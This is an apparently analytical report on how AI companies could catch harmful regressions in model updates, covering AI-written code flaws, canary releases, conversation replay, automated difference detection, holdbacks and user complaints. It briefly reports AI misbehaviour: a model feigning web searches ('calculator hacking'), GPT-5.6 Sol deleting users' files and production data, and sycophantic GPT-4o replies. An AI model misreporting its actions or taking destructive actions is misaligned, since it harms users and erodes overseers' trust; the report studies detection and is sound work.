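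Between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, this method identified 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of them high-severity or critical. Most were recent, with 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register that the real number is likely 5 to 10 times what they detect. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, a project that AI appears to have largely written and that has more than 300 security advisories. Most traces of AI are gone from its history, and the team can confidently link only about 20 of the advisories to AI.

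The monthly increase doesn't show that AI-written code is getting worse, because people are also using AI for more of their code and looking harder for flaws. A low count doesn't show that the code is safe, either. If developers had added AI-written code at a steady rate over those 11 months, and flaws took two years on average to find, only about a fifth of them would have surfaced by the end.

Most of these records are too coarse for judging an update. Liu and colleagues had to group all versions of a tool together, and He and colleagues didn't know which model each project had used. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that developers themselves declare the authorship details in a project's history, and that a file of instructions for an AI agent doesn't prove that the agent wrote a particular line. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* recommends a standard label for AI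 involvement in every commit.

Recording the model's version may not be enough. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 produced secure solutions on 29% of tasks in Cursor but on 19% in Claude Code, so the record would also have to name the agent software. A company's logs can show which version answered each request, but the company would have to keep them for years and match them to code that developers have since edited, moved or copied. On a shared project, a developer in the canary may build on code that a colleague in the control group accepted, and a flaw can arise from the combination of their code.

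### What a check could find within the window

These flaws are in the code from the moment a developer accepts it, so a team that examines the code during the canary can find many of them the same day. Finding them takes years when it happens only by chance.

If reviewers found every flaw, detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 2% to 3% would require reviewing about 3,900 changes from each version. Haynes assumes each review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so reviewing all 7,800 changes would cost about $390,000. A company with a large coding product can afford that.

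An automatic checker is cheaper but less accurate. If it catches half of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of changes that have none, the flagged share rises from 5.90% to 6.35%. A small canary would then need about 23,000 changes to detect the rise, less than a quarter of the 100,000 in the example. This assumes that the checker makes the same mistakes on both versions and that customers let the company examine their code.

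These tools miss some kinds of flaws more often than others. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, readily recognises dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes a user's raw text. The flaw in the passkey example is harder to detect, because nothing in the code looks wrong without information about who is allowed to register a passkey. If an update only increases the number of missing permission checks, the number of flagged changes may barely rise. In a manual check by Liu and colleagues, about 14% of the problems their analysers reported weren't real.

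Security tests catch only the flaws that the people writing them thought of. Haynes describes a fix to the compiler for the Vyper programming language that works only if an array's data is copied before its length is stored. If those two lines are swapped, every functional test still passes, but an attacker can write outside the array's memory. A test can catch this mistake once someone knows about the danger. Code that passes the SusVibes security tests is therefore free of one known flaw but may contain others.

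AI reviewers can reason about what a program is meant to do, so they are more likely to catch missing checks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used several AI agents to audit real applications that people had built mostly by describing what they wanted, and validated the findings. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws and repairs them as the code is written.

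These reviewers vary widely in quality. In *DeepsecBench*, a test by the web-hosting company Vercel of how well models find vulnerabilities, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 found 9 of 231. Vercel estimates that one pass over a large production codebase costs from about $1,200 to more than $5,000, depending on the model. A canary review would need to cover only the changed code and the code it touches, which should cost much less per change.

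A model may also fail to recognise a risk in code it is about to write. The SusVibes agent listed about seven likely weaknesses per task before starting. In tasks where its solution worked but was insecure, the lists still omitted 44% of the weaknesses that the tasks were designed to test. An AI reviewer that missed the same weaknesses would approve the code.

### Whether AI is shortening the delay

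AI tools are finding more flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a count by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, issued 20 security advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with 2 in all of 2025.

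Some of the long-term growth in reports has other causes. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the number of vulnerabilities published each month had already begun to grow faster in October 2022.

Finding more vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean finding them sooner. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied an earlier advance, fuzzers, which test a program automatically by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. They expected the average age of fixed vulnerabilities to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered old flaws, and then fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. In Linux, the researchers saw neither change. AI reviewers may do better because they can find kinds of flaws that fuzzers can't, but the surge of 2026 could still consist largely of years-old flaws.

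The delay would have to be much shorter for many of these flaws to surface during an ordinary canary. If the average fell from two years to six months, 74 of the 1,000 extra flaws would surface within 14 days. For half of them to surface in that time, the average would have to fall to about 20 days.

Early data will also be easy to misread, because any flaw already found in code written in 2026 is less than a year old, whether or not discovery has become faster. To measure whether it has, researchers will have to compare the number of flaws found in the first year of 2026 code with the number found in the first year of older code, and adjust for how many flaws each originally contained.

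## Which remedies catch what the canary misses

A canary limits how many people a bad update reaches before someone notices the fault. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, an update makes 1% of them go badly wrong, and the team notices after two days. A full release would cause 200,000 bad conversations in that time, and a 1% canary would cause 2,000.

A canary also tests the new version on prompts, files and software that no test set contains. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a fixed test set to decide which changes may go live and a canary to decide which ones stay, because a fix can do well on curated cases and still fail on unusual real documents. The argument is sound, although the writers work for FlowX.AI, which sells such systems, and the figures in their example are invented.

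Companies should therefore keep their canaries and add to them. Each addition repairs only some of the five conditions for catching a regression.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Before release, a team can have the new model answer conversations that users had with the old one. No user sees the answers, so the team can reduce noise by collecting as many as its budget allows, and it can spend longer grading them than a canary window would permit. It can also run both versions on the same prompts and compare their answers in pairs.

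Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message, delete everything after it, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other models then grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of its rate in the live service. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to live traffic to check the forecast.

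They compared this with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, using 13 cases in which the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the replay forecasts, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

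Replay did less well against the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than this forecast, which was helped by many rates having barely changed. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

Replay's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. A canary of 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases, but finding them would have required checking the replies for this behavior.

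Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team comparing two versions can remove some of this error by replaying both in the same software, because a distortion that affects both equally cancels out. A distortion that affects only how the new model uses a tool would remain.

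Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. A programming agent may edit files and send requests to other systems, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the team is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead has another model imitate the tools' responses. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses, that figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

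Replay also misses some traffic. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, outside developers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would therefore have missed a fault in reading attachments. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

A more basic problem with replay is that the user's next message depends on the model's answer. Suppose a user keeps bringing up a conspiracy theory. The old model endorses it in 2% of its replies. The new model endorses it in 3% of replies if the previous reply did not, but in 80% if the previous reply did, because the encouraged user presses the point. In the old conversations, only 2% of previous replies are endorsements, so replay gives a rate of 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 80%, or about 4.5%. In a long live conversation, the previous replies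 come from the new model, and the rate r settles where r = 0.03(1 − r) + 0.80r, which is about 13%.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, so simulating more turns may matter little for the misbehaviour they track. It probably matters more for flattery, which the user's reactions reinforce, and for emotional dependence, which takes weeks to develop. A company can have another model play the user, but the result depends on how closely that model resembles real users. That was one of the doubts about the simulated conversations in which GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm.

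### Searching for differences that nobody has named

A grader finds only what it is told to look for, and OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 did not check for sycophancy. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have a language model describe how two versions differ without telling it what kind of difference to expect. This method is more likely to record a fault that nobody expected.

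Their method sorts prompts into groups by subject and collects answers from both versions. For each group, a model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of the difference. A second model then scores how well a new answer fits each version's description, without being told which version wrote the answer. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance. The researchers correct for testing many descriptions at once, so that on average no more than about 5% of those that pass should be false.

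To check the method, the researchers instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt a persona and compared it with an ordinary copy. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. The method produced at least one description of the right persona every time, even though the researchers counted only prompts on subjects other than the persona.

They also examined real changes to small models. One was an edit that altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B. The edited model drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the altered facts concerned Albania's capital. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

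In another case, developers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from personality questions passed, but about 10 of the 50 from prompts that asked the model to continue a statement about a person or thing did. The altered model left more blanks and got more facts wrong. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the method can find, and a company that has live prompts could sensibly use them.

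Writing and testing each description cost about 9 cents, so the 200 descriptions for one pair of models cost about $18, plus the cost of generating the answers. At that price, a company could run the comparison on every update.

The method is much less sensitive to rare changes. Pope and colleagues measure success by the probability that a random answer from one version scores higher than a random answer from the other, where 0.5 is chance. If a trait appears in a share p₁ of one version's answers and p₂ of the other's, even a perfect judge of that trait reaches only 0.5 + (p₂ − p₁)/2. The weakest descriptions that passed in their case studies scored about 0.57, which corresponds to a difference of 14 percentage points. Detecting a habit that appears in one extra answer per hundred would require far more data.

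Someone also has to decide which of the listed differences are harmful, because the list will include every intended improvement, along with changes in tone that some users like and others hate. Even if a list had described HH, the version of GPT-4o that won OpenAI's A/B test, as more flattering, someone with the authority to object would still have had to do so.

### Oversampling the users most at risk

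If a harm is concentrated in a small group, the canary can include more of that group than a random sample would. Suppose heavy users are 1% of all users, and an update raises the share of those users who show signs of dependence from 2% to 4%. A small canary needs about 580 heavy users to detect the rise. A random canary would need about 58,000 users to include that many, while one that deliberately recruits heavy users could need only a few thousand.

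This makes the fault more likely to occur in the canary and easier to distinguish from noise, but it gives an untested version to the people most likely to be harmed by it. Oversampling replayed conversations avoids that problem, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as a way to study rare failures.

Suppose one reply in 100,000 is dangerous, and 80% of the dangerous replies occur in the 1% of conversations that mention a mental health crisis. A random replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about one dangerous reply. If the team draws half of the replay from the crisis conversations, it can expect about 40 dangerous replies. It then has to weight the two halves by their true shares of traffic to estimate the overall rate.

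Because of the weighting, the method gives the team a precise estimate of the risk it already suspected but only a very rough estimate of any other risk. The crisis conversations alone would give an estimate of about 0.8 per 100,000, close to the true rate. But each ordinary conversation in the sample represents 99 times as many live conversations as each crisis conversation does, so a single dangerous reply in an ordinary conversation would raise the estimate to about 2.8 per 100,000.

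### Soak periods, holdbacks and early warnings

A longer soak period helps catch faults that take time to appear, such as Claude Code's idle-session bug. But it adds nothing if the team's metrics don't measure the harm, and it delays good updates as much as bad ones.

If the company keeps some users on the old version as a holdback, it can release on time and still measure effects that appear later. On a service with 100 million users, a 1% holdback contains a million people. If 5% of them answer a questionnaire, that is 50,000 answers, enough to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.02 standard deviations when compared with an equally large sample of users on the new version.

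A holdback can detect harm after 90 days but can't prevent most of it, because 99% of users have the new version throughout. Giving the new version to only 1% of users for 90 days before releasing it to everyone else would prevent that harm, but few companies would accept the delay. The company must also keep serving an old model, and people in the holdback go without any safety improvements in the new one. If the company releases three more updates during the 90 days, the comparison measures the combined effect of all four.

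Google faced a similar problem with advertising. Showing more adverts raises revenue at once, but users may gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured this learning by showing two random groups of users different adverts at first, then showing both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. They used such experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

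A chatbot company could copy the design by giving some users a warmer version for eight weeks, then returning everyone to the same version and comparing how often the two groups confide in it. The company would have to disregard the first days after the switch, when some people would still be upset at losing the warmer version.

An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. Let S be the early measurement, such as distress in the second week when a conversation ends, and Y the later outcome, such as dependence after six months. The company learns from past data what value of Y to expect for each value of S. The forecast for a new version is right only if users with the same S go on to have the same average Y on both versions:

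E[Y | S, new version] = E[Y | S, old version]

This is the surrogate assumption, and it fails if the update affects the outcome in a way the early measurement doesn't capture. For example, a new version might leave second-week distress unchanged but slowly replace users' friends. The assumption also fails if the company trains the model to lower S, since the model may learn to stop users expressing distress without making them less dependent.

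Medicine has a notorious example of a surrogate measure improving while the outcome got worse. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats they had already been shown to suppress. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the rate on a placebo, where 26 of 743 had died.

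A company can test a surrogate by following several past updates for months and checking whether the early measurement predicted the later harm each time. This test requires long holdbacks, so surrogates can reduce how often the company needs holdbacks but can't replace them.

### How drug surveillance handles late evidence

Regulators expect to miss some side effects before approval, so they keep collecting evidence afterwards. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

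After approval, doctors and parents could report suspected side effects to a national database. By early July 1999 it contained 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination, and in 12 of them symptoms began within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, chance alone would produce 1,500,000 × 0.00051 × 7/365, or about 15 cases, in the week after a dose.

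The count alone therefore proved nothing, but such databases normally receive reports of only some cases, and 13 of the 15 had followed the first of the three doses, a pattern that chance would not explain well. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. A later study compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found that the risk was about 20 times higher in the two weeks or so after the first dose. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants.

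The reports raised a suspicion that a comparison group then settled. Chatbot companies receive complaints but mostly lack a comparison group, because no hospital records who became dependent on a chatbot, and users often don't know which version they had. A company could get closer by recording the exact version with every complaint and comparing the people who complained with similar users who did not.

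### What the companies promised

After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

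An expert's objection helps when the metrics improve even though the behaviour has got worse, because the expert judges the behaviour itself. But objections can be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful, and expert testers object to 6 of those and to 18 of the 90 good ones. Three quarters of their objections would be to good updates. A company can reject fewer good updates by treating an objection as a reason to hold the update and run a specific test. With HH, that would have meant spending a few days measuring flattery in replayed conversations.

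The public evidence of what followed is mixed. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests, and in August 2026 it published a safety document for a fairly routine ChatGPT update, which fits its promise to communicate. It released that update despite the self-harm regression in simulated conversations. The release doesn't clearly break OpenAI's promises, because the live tests it relied on measured bad replies, not whether users liked the model. But OpenAI again gave live tests more weight than a warning from offline testing. If testers have blocked any launches since 2025, outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

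Anthropic made more specific promises after the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and test the effect of each line. Any change that might make the model less intelligent would also get a soak period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, which matters because an internal experiment had made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce.

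These measures address the causes Anthropic found. Testing each line of the prompt would probably have caught the instruction to write less, but the new measures would have done little about the lower reasoning effort, which was a deliberate trade-off.

### User reports as a detector

Users can notice faults that no metric records, and they can do so after the canary window closes. In autumn 2025, developers complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse since a new model arrived on September 15. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that neither OpenAI's own use of the product nor its main metrics showed a problem. OpenAI investigated anyway. It changed Codex's feedback command so engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

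The team found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, which showed up both in tests and in a statistical model of which users came back. Codex also did worse after summarising a long conversation to free up space, and more sessions were reaching that point. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer.

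The language bug shows how complaints can lead to a better metric. Once users have described the symptom, a program can count unexpected changes of language with very little computation. If 0.25% of sessions were affected, a canary of 1,200 sessions would have a 95% chance of containing at least one affected session.

Some users reported that Codex had become slower, which suggested higher latency, but measured latency had improved. The team found that the model sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits, so a user could wait longer even though each request ran faster.

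OpenAI's investigation missed another fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, traces it to a security change in a version of Codex released on October 1. The user reported the fault on January 8, 2026, with the cause and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. By the time of the report, the fault had been live for 99 days, including the week when OpenAI's engineers were looking for this kind of problem.

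Specific reports can work much faster. In July 2026, three developers said that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files or live data while working on their systems. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) wrote on July 15 that nobody had confirmed a single flaw, but that OpenAI had documented related behaviour in testing before the release. A day later, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had looked into a handful of reports. Sottiaux said that in most of them, the user had given the model full access without the usual protections. The model then tried to redirect the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder and deleted the home folder by mistake.

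A canary could easily include none of a handful of cases. The server would have recorded each case as a successful session, but the users noticed because their files were gone.

In August, paying users began to suspect that ChatGPT was giving them a weaker model than the one they had selected. One user posted details of a request in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user had asked for GPT-5.6 on August 23, but the server's data named GPT-5.5-mini. The same user saw service return to normal on August 26. Another user wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that sent about 3% of turns in the Pro and Thinking modes to the smaller model. The 3% figure comes from that user's post, not directly from OpenAI.

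The fault doesn't explain every complaint. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account, so it may have deliberately restricted some users. Others reported missing files and long tasks that stopped after about 25 minutes, and nobody has publicly confirmed why.

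A company can check for this kind of routing fault without waiting for complaints. Suppose the selected model fails 5% of the time and the smaller model fails 20% of the time. Sending 3% of turns to the smaller model then raises the overall failure rate to 5.45%, and a small canary needs about 20,000 judged conversations to detect the rise. A program that compares the model each user selected with the model that answered would have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch within 100 turns. It would only have to ignore OpenAI's intentional switches.

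The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September were much vaguer. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes users who thought the model had become less intelligent within days of its release. Chinese-language users complained most, and many believed OpenAI was sending their requests to a cheaper model. The report presents a new version of the app as the start of a fix, but quotes no statement from OpenAI. Some users said the new version helped a little, but none of this establishes that the model had changed.

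快科技 also notes that such complaints appear a few days after almost every release, which makes them weak evidence. Suppose 10% of updates are harmful, and a wave of complaints follows 95% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. A wave of complaints then raises the probability of harm only from 10% to about 12%. If users instead report a specific, reproducible fault after half of the harmful updates and 1% of the harmless ones, such a report raises the probability to about 85%.

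Users have started to build their own tests to make their complaints more specific. 快科技 mentions a web page that has the user give ChatGPT three random challenges and paste back the answers. Models asked for random numbers tend to produce certain numbers more often, and the page uses these patterns to guess which model replied. The test works only for OpenAI's models, and it can't show whether the right model has become worse. But it could turn a suspicion about routing into a claim that OpenAI can check against its logs.
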